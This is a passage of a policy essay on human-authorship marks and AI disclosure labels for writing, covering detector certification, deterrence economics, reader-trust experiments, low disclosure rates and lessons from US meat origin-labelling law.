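The Guild answers the complaint that this is only an honour system by pointing to publishing contracts, which it argues nobody would describe that way. In these contracts, authors promise that a book is original and that its facts are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Publishers don't check these promises before signing, and rely instead on the author's legal liability.

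Writer Beware replies that these marks are inherently deceptive, because most readers will assume that someone has checked the book. Literary Hub's article, for example, states that authors "submit their work for third party verification", but the third party verifies their identity, not their work. If a literary journalist can make this mistake, many book buyers probably will too.

The contract comparison is also weaker than it looks. A publisher has paid for the book, has editors who work with the author for months, and can sue under the contract. A reader has spent perhaps $20, has never seen the licence and has little reason to investigate. The Guild can sue on readers' behalf, but it expects enforcement costs that "can easily run into the six figures". Even charging the $10 fee on all 5,000 titles would have raised only $50,000.

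Promises about AI are sometimes false. Writer Beware mentions a cover artist who falsely swore that a book's artwork involved no AI. The Guild could make its mark more accurate without inspections by adding the words "author's declaration". The mark would be less impressive on a cover, but readers would know they were relying on the author's word.

### Marks that test the text

Other services examine the book. Verify My Writing runs the text through the detector Pangram and gives it a "human score". An author whose book scores 95 or more can download a "Certified Human Written" seal. Scanning costs up to $90, and certificates cost another $10.

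Scanning text with a detector has the advantage of not depending on the author's honesty. The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, but a detector would at least expose the laziest cheats. A more careful cheat could reword the text until it passed and, if the service allows repeated scans, use the results to find which passages still needed work. At $90 a scan, 20 attempts would cost $1,800.

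Authortegrity planned to combine a detector with other evidence, such as early drafts, identity checks, people who would vouch for the author, and books published before 2022. Its founder didn't expect to detect every cheat, but wanted to make the process too much trouble for people who generate books in bulk and easy enough for real authors. That makes sense for sellers who earn a few dollars per title, but less sense for someone who stands to gain thousands from one. The service also counted a book as human if a person had created at least 50% of it, so the example report could have qualified for its mark under several of the measures discussed earlier. It opened for sign-ups in October 2024 and was on hold by January 2026.

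A labelling body that ran a detector on every title could also require a signed declaration like the Guild's, which would give it legal grounds to act if the detector flagged a title and the suspicion was confirmed.

### When cheating pays

Whether any of these schemes deters fraud depends on three quantities. Let *G* be the gain from a false label, *p* the chance that someone proves it false, and *F* everything the author then loses, including refunds, damages and future sales. Cheating pays on average when:

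*G* > *p* × *F*

In the earlier lemons example, a seller who hid the use of a model earned an extra $2,000 per report. If only one false label in 100 is detected, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to cancel a $2,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 |
| 4% | $50,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 |
| 80% | $2,500 |

A court is unlikely to award $200,000 over one report, and many authors couldn't pay it. Constant's case shows the same limit on a larger scale. The *Star* estimated that his grain was worth about half of what he sold it for, so the fraud brought in roughly $70 million extra. Forfeiting $128 million would have made the fraud unprofitable at any detection rate above about 55%, but most of the money was gone. He couldn't avoid prison by spending the proceeds, but prosecutors have rarely brought criminal charges even for organic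 fraud, and would presumably be even less likely to prosecute a novelist.

Permanently losing the mark may be a more realistic threat. An author who expected to earn the $2,000 premium on two reports a year for ten years would lose $40,000. The threat works only if the mark is worth having and the author can't return under another name, which is another reason to check identities. It wouldn't deter someone who planned to sell one report and disappear.

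The other option is to raise the chance of detection. Suppose the labelling body picked 5% of titles at random, asked their authors for drafts and an explanation of how they worked, and exposed 80% of the cheats among them. The overall chance of detection would be 4%, so the penalty would have to exceed $50,000. The loss of future premiums would account for $40,000 of that, so damages would have to be a little over $10,000. If each audit took three hours at $50 an hour, the cost would be $7.50 per registered title, which is less than the Guild's fee for non-members.

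An 80% catch rate is probably optimistic, because authors can easily forge drafts. Random audits would still be much better than waiting for complaints. The labelling body should choose the auditor and pay from a common fund, because authors who chose their own would have an incentive to pick a lenient one. It could also audit past offenders more often. In one of USDA's *Settlement Agreements*, a business accepted two unannounced inspections within 24 months, at its own expense.

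Organic rules also offer a model for publishers, who can now license the Guild's mark for whole batches of books. When many small farmers apply as a group, the group must inspect every member each year. The certifier watches some of those inspections and visits a sample of members itself. The sample must be at least 1.4 times the square root of the membership or 2% of it, whichever is higher, and must include every member the certifier considers high-risk. For a publisher with 900 authors, the minimum would be 42 authors. A publisher that had to check its own authors first would have a reason to reject doubtful manuscripts before an outsider found them.

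### What could replace the volume check

Volume reconciliation exposed Constant, but it's harder to apply to writing, because a model can produce a book without leaving a delivery note or an invoice that mentions the book. The author may pay a flat monthly subscription and have many legitimate uses for it. If the author runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no outside company would have a record.

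Auditors can partly get around this by comparing sales with capacity. Investigators didn't need a receipt for every load of ordinary grain that Constant bought, because he had too little organic land to explain his sales. For human writing, the scarce input is working time. If a 10,000-word report takes 40 hours, a full-time author with 2,000 working hours a year can write 50, so an auditor would have reason to question an author who sells 80 a year as unaided work.

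The Guild's ten-title limit is a rough, generous version of this check. Writing ten 90,000-word novels in a year would require about 2,500 words a day. Very few authors write that much, so someone could write two novels, have a model write three more, and stay well under the limit.

Time is also harder to verify than land. An inspector can measure a field and look up typical yields, but one honest author may write five times as fast as another, and nobody else records the hours. A capacity check limits the scale of fraud but doesn't prevent it, because a cheat could stay within a believable total, as Constant could have done by selling less.

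Comparing output with payroll would work better for publishers. A company that sells 500 reports a year as human-written would need about 20,000 hours of writing at 40 hours each, or ten full-time writers. If its payroll and freelance invoices cover only three, those writers probably didn't write most of the reports. Payments to other people are harder to fake than drafts, because the writers and the tax authorities also have records of them.

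Writers might still be using models without telling the publisher. As with the ten feed mills, a labelling body could check for this by collecting figures from every publisher. If a freelancer billed five publishers for 2,000 hours each in one year, no single publisher would notice a problem, but the labelling body would see that the total of 10,000 hours exceeds the 8,760 hours in a year.

A lone author who sells a few reports leaves no such trail, so the labelling body would depend on audits and tips. Constant's competitors could see his prices and guess his volumes, whereas a reader who suspects a novel usually has only its style as evidence. The Guild asks readers and authors to report misuse, but editors, co-authors and former assistants are more likely to know how a work was written. They would need a confidential way to report misuse, and the labelling body would need to ask for messages,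 drafts or other evidence before accusing anyone.

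## How readers react and whether authors disclose

Audits are worth paying for only if authors gain something by hiding their use of AI. The running example uses invented prices of $3,000 for a report that a person wrote unaided and $500 for one that a model wrote. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how readers react to AI labels. In most of them, readers penalized work labeled as AI, but by far less than the example's 83% price cut.

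### What an AI label does to trust

A typical experiment gives all participants the same text but tells only some that AI produced it, so any difference in their ratings comes from the label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which about 2,000 Americans rated 16 news headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average. Labelling false headlines "False" had more than three times that effect. The AI label lowered scores as much for true headlines as for false ones, and it also lowered them for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

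*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a similar effect in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy but didn't change their support for it.

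Other experiments measure what readers think of the person who used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the user, and that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented this. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Readers rated the writing an average of 6.2% lower when they believed AI was involved, according to the Ross School of Business' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

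Readers may be right to trust a news article a little less when it carries an AI label. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* checked 100 articles that a detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. It found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The articles date from the summer of 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

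### Light use and heavy use

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with 3,000 American and British participants, tested what readers thought "AI-generated" meant. The label no longer had a significant effect when participants learned either that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the penalty was about the same as when they had no explanation. Readers apparently assume full automation unless told otherwise.

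Later experiments suggest that a precise label may not remove the penalty for an author who used a model lightly. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to read texts and rate the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, highlighted the sentences concerned, and asked for new ratings. AI had in fact written all the texts. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability fell as the stated percentage rose.

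Trust fell further for personal letters than for factual descriptions, and one participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supposedly contributed 10% of it. Nakano and colleagues asked the same people for a second rating straight after the disclosure, which may have exaggerated these effects by encouraging people to change their minds.

In creative writing, disclosing a little help from AI may lower readers' ratings as much as disclosing a lot. Raj and colleagues showed readers prize-winning short stories by human authors. Some readers believed that AI had written the story, and others that a person had written it using AI. Both groups marked the stories down by almost exactly the same amount.

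These results may differ because the researchers asked different questions. Altay and Gilardi asked whether a headline was accurate, and a journalist's involvement is a good reason to trust its accuracy. Readers judging an apology or a short story care about the author's sincerity and effort, which fact-checking cannot restore. The label "Reviewed by a qualified engineer" would therefore help a report on flood defences more than a similar label would help a novel.

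The length of a disclosure is a separate problem. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested short and long disclosures on news articles that AI had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then saw one-line disclosures, while another saw a paragraph that described AI's tasks, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. After each set, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. Half would have subscribed after the set with no disclosure.

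| AI's role in the articles | Would subscribe, one-line disclosure | Would subscribe, detailed disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Minor edits | 50% | 33% |
| Most of the writing | 38% | 22% |

The sample was only 34 people after the researchers excluded six who had missed a disclosure, and the 22% represents four people out of 18. The detailed version also reduced subscriptions, even though it mentioned human review. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Several suggested a short label with more detail on request, which would suit the example report. Its cover could say that a person and a model wrote it, and the 36-word statement of who did what could go inside.

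### What buyers pay

In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by people than for AI work. But Abel and Johnson point out in an article on AI-generated creative writing that the preferences people state may not affect what they buy.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested this with real money. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and a model designed others without human help. Buyers tried each game and stated how much they would pay to play it, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. When they didn't know who had designed the games, they offered 6.8 cents more on average for the games the model designed alone. When they did know, they offered 6.0 cents more, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.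 Buyers had noticed the information, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of the games.

Every "human" game in this market was a mixed work, because AI wrote the code. Buyers would not pay extra for a person's direction, but they might have paid extra for a game that someone had coded by hand. The games also lasted only about a minute, so the results are weak evidence about the market for memoirs.

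If the 6.2% drop in ratings for creative writing carried over to the price of reports, disclosure would cost the author $186 on a $3,000 report. Fraud would then be much easier to deter, because with a 4% chance of detection the penalty would need to exceed only $4,650, compared with $50,000 when a false label gains the author $2,000.

Ratings don't measure what a client will pay, though, and a client may have other reasons to pay less. One of Prajod and colleagues' participants saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that relied mostly on AI, because anyone could get the same news directly. Similarly, a client who learns that a model wrote a report for a few dollars may refuse to pay $3,000 for it, even if it is excellent. This objection is stronger against a wholly AI-written report than against one that took 40 hours of human work, so authors who combine human and AI work have good reason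 to want a label that distinguishes the two.

### How often authors disclose

The detector Pangram flagged about 9% of the articles in the American newspaper study as containing AI text. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Allowing for sampling error, the disclosure rate among all flagged articles is probably between 2% and 7%.

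False positives hardly affect this figure. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost no journalists could have been using ChatGPT. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false positives, or two of the 200 the researchers read.

It is harder to know what disclosure the other articles needed. Pangram classed 43% of the flagged articles as mixed, and it can't show whether AI wrote some paragraphs or only polished them. A reporter may also have quoted a statement without knowing that a model wrote it. But even if no mixed article needed a disclosure, and all seven disclosures were in fully AI-generated articles, the disclosure rate would be only about 6%.

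Scientists appear to disclose even less often, although many of their journals require it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these policies required authors to declare its use. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full texts they checked, 76 (about 0.1%) declared using AI. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, when, by their estimate, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that declared it.

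That ratio implies that AI use had reached about 17%. He and Bu got this figure from a statistical method that estimates the share of AI writing across a large group of papers rather than counting individual papers, so it can't identify the authors who failed to disclose. The method may also misclassify formulaic technical prose or second-language writing habits as AI. If such errors accounted for five of the 17 percentage points, there would still be about 28 papers with signs of AI for every declaration.

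The number of declarations is probably also too low. He and Bu looked for them in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for a statement just before the references, in the cover letter or through the submission system. Even if the true number were ten times as high, only 1% of papers would have disclosed AI use. Some of the papers that didn't disclose it may have used AI only to polish language, which the estimate can't separate from heavier use.

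The policies seem to have had little effect. AI writing grew at much the same rate in journals with and without them. About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, close to the share of journals that had one. He and Bu suggest that authors may not understand the rules, or may fear that reviewers will doubt their originality. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) also notes that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, while authors worry about how a disclosure statement will make their work look.

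### Why honest authors stay silent

In theory, authors would disclose even without a rule, because buyers would come to treat silence as an admission, as Kuchler and colleagues argued. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose clients would pay $3,000 for a report with no AI text and $25 less for each percentage point of AI text, down to $500 for a report written entirely by AI. Suppose also that authors' AI shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If nobody discloses, clients assume an average share of 50% and pay $1,750. An author with a 20% share could get $2,500 by proving it, so that author discloses, and so does everyone else below 50%. Clients then know that authors who haven't disclosed have shares between 50% and 100%, and offer them $1,125. Everyone below 75% now discloses, and the process continues until only authors whose reports are entirely AI text have nothing to gain by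 disclosing.

Even the first step requires more proof than an author's word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished writing used to be some evidence of competence because it took education and effort. Now anyone can produce it with little effort. In their experiment with 81 people, participants who could judge only by the prose couldn't distinguish accurate summaries from fluent invented ones. Drafts and writing logs are better evidence, but someone determined to cheat can forge them.

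Unravelling also requires buyers to suspect authors who don't disclose. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that readers instead assume unlabelled headlines are human work. If clients made the same assumption about reports, an author who said nothing would receive $3,000 whatever the AI share, and disclosing AI use would only lower the author's pay.

A crude label makes that cut larger. Under the prices above, an honest author with a 20% AI share should lose $500. But if the only available label is "AI-generated" and clients take it to mean full automation, the author loses $2,500. A label that stated the percentage would reduce the loss to $500 if clients believed it, but the author would still do better by not disclosing.

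Authors who don't disclose AI use risk being exposed by someone else, which reduces trust more than disclosure does, according to the University of Arizona's account of Schilke and Reimann's research. If exposure reduced trust three times as much as disclosure, authors would still lose less trust on average by saying nothing whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three. Readers alone are unlikely to expose anyone. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers could not detect AI involvement unaided, and by default they did not penalize posts refined with AI when nobody disclosed it.

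### What readers infer from unlabelled work

At the disclosure rate in the newspaper study, a reader would learn almost nothing from a missing label. Of 1,000 articles, about 91 would contain AI text, and about three of those would be labelled. Of the remaining 997 articles, 88 would still contain AI text, which is 8.8%, compared with 9.1% of all articles. If authors disclosed AI use 90% of the time, the share among unlabelled articles would fall to about 1%, and a missing label would be good evidence of human writing.

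Readers may not make this calculation. Research on fact-checking has found an "implied truth effect", in which people believe unmarked stories more when other stories carry warnings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. AI labels on images can have a similar effect. In one experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), the labels made people more willing to believe false claims that appeared with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims that appeared with labelled AI images. However, Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how readers rated unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to text.

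Labels can also make readers more suspicious. In a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A reader who knows that some books in a shop are AI-written has a reason to wonder about each one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as such a market, where readers can suspect any title because they can't reliably check where it came from.

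Those suspicions may fall on the wrong books. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of art, people tend to assume that humans made the unlabelled works they like, even when AI made them. If readers do the same with books, they will mistake well-written AI novels for human work and suspect human authors of clumsy novels of using AI.

A labelling body could avoid some of these problems, such as authors' incentive to hide AI use, by labelling human work instead. Some of Nakano and colleagues' participants thought more highly of an author after learning that the text contained no AI writing, so human authors would have a reason to apply. But a missing "human authored" mark would be informative only once most eligible authors had one. Most books without the Authors Guild's mark probably come from authors who have never applied for it.

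### Whether the penalty will fade

Readers may stop minding AI as it becomes an ordinary writing tool. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Before participants read the article, the researchers explained to half of them what generative AI was and how news organisations used it. The explanation reduced the penalty, although the researchers had expected an increase. Nakano and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of authors who used it.

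Raj and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The penalty they measured persisted in experiments from March 2023 to June 2024, and familiarity with AI tools made no consistent difference. They consider its future an open question. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's more recent experiment showed no such penalty, but they were paying for games, so the contrast doesn't show that attitudes have changed.

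Surveys from 2025 suggest that acceptance was still low. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* cites an Edelman Trust Barometer figure that only 32% of Americans trusted AI. The newspaper study cites another survey in which 19% of people were comfortable reading AI-generated material and 30% were comfortable with mixed material. Showing a trend would require repeating the same questions or experiments over several years.

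If the penalty disappeared, the lemons problem would disappear too. Some readers of a report on flood defences might still want to know who had checked it, because they would be relying on its facts.

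## When compulsory origin labels fail or survive challenge

If few authors disclose AI use voluntarily, a government could require them to. The United States required origin labels on beef and pork from 2009 to 2015. A federal appeals court heard a free-speech challenge and declined to block the labels, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that they discriminated against imported animals, and Congress repealed the requirement. Compulsory AI labels could meet similar objections, because they would also force people to make a statement and keep records to support it.

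### What the meat labels required

Congress passed the labelling law in 2002, but opponents held up its funding and the final rule took effect only in March 2009. The rule defined the origin of meat by where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (2015) describes four labels for whole cuts such as steaks and chops.

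| The animal's history | Label under the 2009 rule |
|---|---|
| Born, raised and slaughtered in the US | "Product of the United States" |
| Born abroad, raised and slaughtered in the US | Both countries, in any order |
| Imported for immediate slaughter | Both countries, foreign one first |
| No step in the US | The foreign country |

A shopper who read "Product of the United States and Canada" couldn't tell which steps had happened in which country. A plant that processed animals of different origins on the same day could also put a mixed-origin label on meat from animals that had never left the United States.

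The records behind these labels were much more detailed than the labels themselves. Farms and slaughterhouses had to know where each animal had been born and raised, tell the next buyer and keep the evidence for a year. Yet restaurants, small grocers and makers of processed food didn't have to label their meat. Ranchers couldn't know whether a steer's meat would be sold in a supermarket or a restaurant, so they had to track every animal.

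Slaughterhouses that bought animals from several countries also had to keep them apart by origin. The cheapest way to comply was to buy only American animals, and some slaughterhouses paid less for imported ones to cover the extra cost.

### Why the WTO ruled against them

Canada and Mexico complained that the rule treated their livestock unfairly, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed. It found that the record-keeping the rule required was "disproportionate" to what shoppers learned, and that nothing in the case explained the mismatch.

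The burden was disproportionate partly because much of the tracked meat reached consumers without a label. Mavroidis and Saggi, in *What is not so Cool about US–COOL Regulations*, argue that the Appellate Body didn't have enough information to find discrimination, and that it should have considered discrimination together with whether the labels restricted trade more than necessary.

USDA responded in 2013 by putting more information on the label, such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". It also stopped plants from using one mixed label for a whole day's meat. USDA estimated that losing this flexibility cost packers $7.16 for each head of cattle they had been mixing and $1.79 for each hog. Across both industries, keeping meat of different origins apart cost nearly three times as much as changing the labels.

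The new labels were clearer, but they still failed. A WTO summary of the 2015 ruling lists the heavier record-keeping, the potential for inaccurate labels and the exemptions among the problems. In December 2015 arbitrators capped retaliation by Canada and Mexico at about $1 billion a year, mostly for Canada. Congress repealed the beef and pork requirements on 18 December, three days before the WTO authorised the retaliation, so neither country imposed the tariffs.

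Bown and Brewster (2017), in *US–COOL Retaliation*, consider the sum implausibly large. Annual US imports of cattle and hogs from the two countries had never exceeded $2.5 billion before the labels, and they reached $2.9 billion in 2014 with the labels still in force. Imports fell in 2009, but the labels took effect during a worldwide recession.

An AI disclosure law could repeat the mismatch the WTO criticised. If authors had to log every edit for 40 hours and then print only the letters "AI", readers would get almost none of the information the authors had collected. The 36-word statement suggested earlier would be more proportionate, because authors could write it from ordinary notes.

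### What shoppers gained

USDA's *Removal of Mandatory Country of Origin Labeling Requirements for Beef and Pork* (2016) estimates that repeal would save businesses at most $1.8 billion. This is an upper limit because it relies on first-year costs, and businesses had since found cheaper ways to comply. USDA had used an economic model to estimate the eventual loss to the whole economy from labeling at only $234 million, even though that figure also covered other labelled foods.

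USDA never quantified the benefit of origin labels to shoppers. Its chief economist told Congress in 2015 that labelling all the covered foods cost $2.6 billion a year and brought little measurable benefit (Food Safety News, 2015). USDA also reasoned that if shoppers had valued the information enough to pay for it, more companies would have labelled their meat voluntarily.

The lack of voluntary labels doesn't prove indifference to origin, because it could also reflect distrust of the available label. At the time, "Product of USA" could still appear on imported meat, so a packer with wholly American beef would have struggled to stand out. Similarly, low demand for today's human-authorship marks wouldn't prove that readers don't care who wrote a book.

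### Why the labels survived a free-speech challenge

Meat companies also argued that the 2013 rule violated the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. American courts apply different tests to such laws, depending on the speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, which covers most laws that regulate speech by its content, the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.
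- Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers restrictions on commercial speech, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and fit it reasonably well.
- Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, unless this is unduly burdensome.

In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), the meat companies argued that *Zauderer*, a case about deceptive advertising, applied only to such advertising. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed. It held that the government had a substantial interest in origin labels, citing shoppers' interest in them, the labels' possible use in a disease outbreak, and a history of similar requirements going back to 1890. The companies accepted that the required facts were true but objected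 to the word "slaughtered", which the rule let them replace with "harvested".

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but warned that a wish to inform consumers can't by itself justify a compulsory label. Otherwise a state could make businesses disclose their owners' politics, or make doctors disclose whether they had ever performed an abortion. AI labels don't have a history comparable to that of origin labels, so a government would have a stronger case if it could show that the labels prevented deception.

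### How courts have treated AI disclosure laws

Recent laws about AI in elections have done badly in court. California let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), a federal district judge ruled for parodists who had challenged the law. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains that the judge applied strict scrutiny while accepting that California had a compelling interest in fair elections.

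Hawaii's law let people comply by adding a disclaimer, which on a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. A judge struck the law down in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The judge found that Hawaii hadn't shown that fact-checking, voter education and existing laws would be inadequate, and that the law was too vague because it punished people for risking harm to a candidate's prospects and left officials to judge that risk.

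Disclosure laws aimed at businesses have had mixed results in court. New York requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and a federal court upheld the law under *Zauderer* (*N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*). Another New York ruling requires the social network X to disclose its content moderation policies, even if those policies are controversial (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies*, 2026). But the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on content moderation reports in 2024 (Lawfare), and the court in a Texas case about food warnings refused to apply *Zauderer* because the required message was controversial (DLA Piper, 2026).

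None of these cases involved a label on AI-written text, but they suggest that where such a label appears would matter. A notice on the sales page for the example report would describe a product, so *Zauderer* might apply. A notice inside a report on flood policy would be harder to defend, because selling a report doesn't make its contents commercial speech.

### Is "AI-generated" a plain fact?

"AI-generated" accurately describes the 1,000 words that a model wrote and nobody changed, but not the whole report, because the author drafted most of it. "Contains AI-generated text" is true of the report, but readers may take it to mean that a model did nearly everything. The D.C. Circuit left open whether a true disclosure could be too one-sided or incomplete to qualify under *Zauderer*, and an author could argue that this one is.

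AI labels could follow the 2013 meat label and name each production step. People can dispute whether beef from a Canadian-born steer is American, but not that the steer was born in Canada. An AI label could read, "Outlined by a model; 70% drafted by the author and 30% by a model." The author could know each of these facts.

A compulsory label couldn't be so long that it crowded out the author's message, since courts have rejected disclaimers too detailed to fit on a business card. It would also be hard to call a label uncontroversial if the author denied using AI and a regulator imposed the label because a detector had flagged the text.

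### Do origin rules protect incumbents?

Canada and Mexico argued that the meat labels were really meant to protect American ranchers. The WTO panel disagreed and accepted that the labels' purpose was to inform consumers. The labels still favoured American animals, so a rule can protect incumbents even when its stated purpose is genuine.

Incumbents may also be on both sides of a labeling dispute. ASIL's *The WTO Ruling on U.S. Country of Origin Labeling ("COOL")* describes a dispute between American cattlemen and large packers and food processors. In publishing, established authors might welcome rules that made AI-assisted work more expensive, while large publishers that used AI might oppose them.

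Large publishers could spread the cost of record-keeping over more titles. If a system costs $2,000 a year, a publisher with 500 titles pays $4 a title, while one with five pays $400. USDA's figures for meat put the average saving from repeal at $462 per farm and $47,863 per slaughterhouse or wholesaler, but they don't give small businesses' costs as a share of their sales.

Small traders face the same problem when they claim lower tariffs under a trade agreement. If proving origin costs $600 and the lower rate saves 2.5% of a shipment's value, an importer saves $5,000 on a $200,000 shipment and gains by making the claim. On a $20,000 shipment the saving is only $500, so the importer does better to pay the full tariff even though the goods qualify. Small publishers might likewise forgo a human-authorship mark they qualify for.

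Rules that cover all AI use would also be hard on people who need help with wording. A scientist who writes in a second language might have to label every paper because a model polished it, while a native speaker with equally original ideas might need no label. Disabled writers who rely on AI tools might have to document almost every sentence. Exempting minor corrections and word prediction would help some of these writers, but not those who need a model to rebuild whole sentences. A label that separated ideas from wording would at least give them credit for their arguments.

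### The case for protecting human creators

Hiding origin also does harm. A discussion paper from the National Agricultural Law Center (2013) argues that packers fought the meat labels because they could buy cheaper foreign cattle and sell the beef under the same label as American beef. Their opposition doesn't prove this motive, since they also had to pay to segregate cattle by origin. But the mechanism is plausible, and it also hurts human authors in the lemons example.

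In that example, each human author loses $500 a report when one report in five is secretly written by a model. An author who writes 50 reports a year loses $25,000.

The loss is much smaller if clients care less about origin. If they paid only 6.2% less for AI work, in line with the fall in ratings that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing, the human author would lose about $37 a report, or $1,860 a year. Keeping records at $50 a report would then cost more than it recovered.

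### Three ways to design the law

A government could require labels for all AI use, require them only where deception does harm, or leave them voluntary and punish false claims. The table compares the cost of records under each option for 1,000 reports, at $50 each. In this example, 600 authors used AI, 60 of their reports are in fields where deception does harm, and 100 of the other 400 authors apply for a human-authorship mark.

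| Design | Reports needing records | Cost | What a missing label or mark suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for all AI use | 600 | $30,000 | No AI use, if authors comply |
| Compulsory where deception does harm | 60 | $3,000 | No AI use in those fields, if authors comply |
| Voluntary, with penalties for false claims | 100 | $5,000 | Very little |

A law requiring labels for all AI use would, in theory, cover the most work. But if authors obeyed it as rarely as they seem to obey journals' disclosure policies, it would burden the honest ones, and readers still couldn't tell from a missing label whether AI was used. In the United States, the law would also cover much political and artistic writing, where it would be hardest to defend.

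The narrower rule is cheap only if authors know from the start whether it will apply. A freelancer who can't tell whether a client will use a text in a covered field has to keep records for everything, as ranchers did, and the cost could rise back towards $30,000. Hawaii's law also shows that a rule can target harmful deception and still fail in court. A rule about what sellers tell paying customers would be easier to defend than one about what citizens post during an election.

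Those who expect to benefit from voluntary marks, such as "Made in USA" claims, pay the cost of using them. A law that punishes false claims does not compel anyone to speak, and the Constitution gives fraud little protection. But such a law does not reach sellers who use an AI model and say nothing about it.

Voluntary marks are probably the best choice for most writing, because there is little evidence that readers would pay much for compulsory labels. A narrow duty to disclose AI use could cover sales where the client pays for a particular person's judgement, such as an expert's opinion on whether a flood wall is safe. The expert would know about the duty before starting work, and the client would have an obvious reason to care whether a model formed the opinion.
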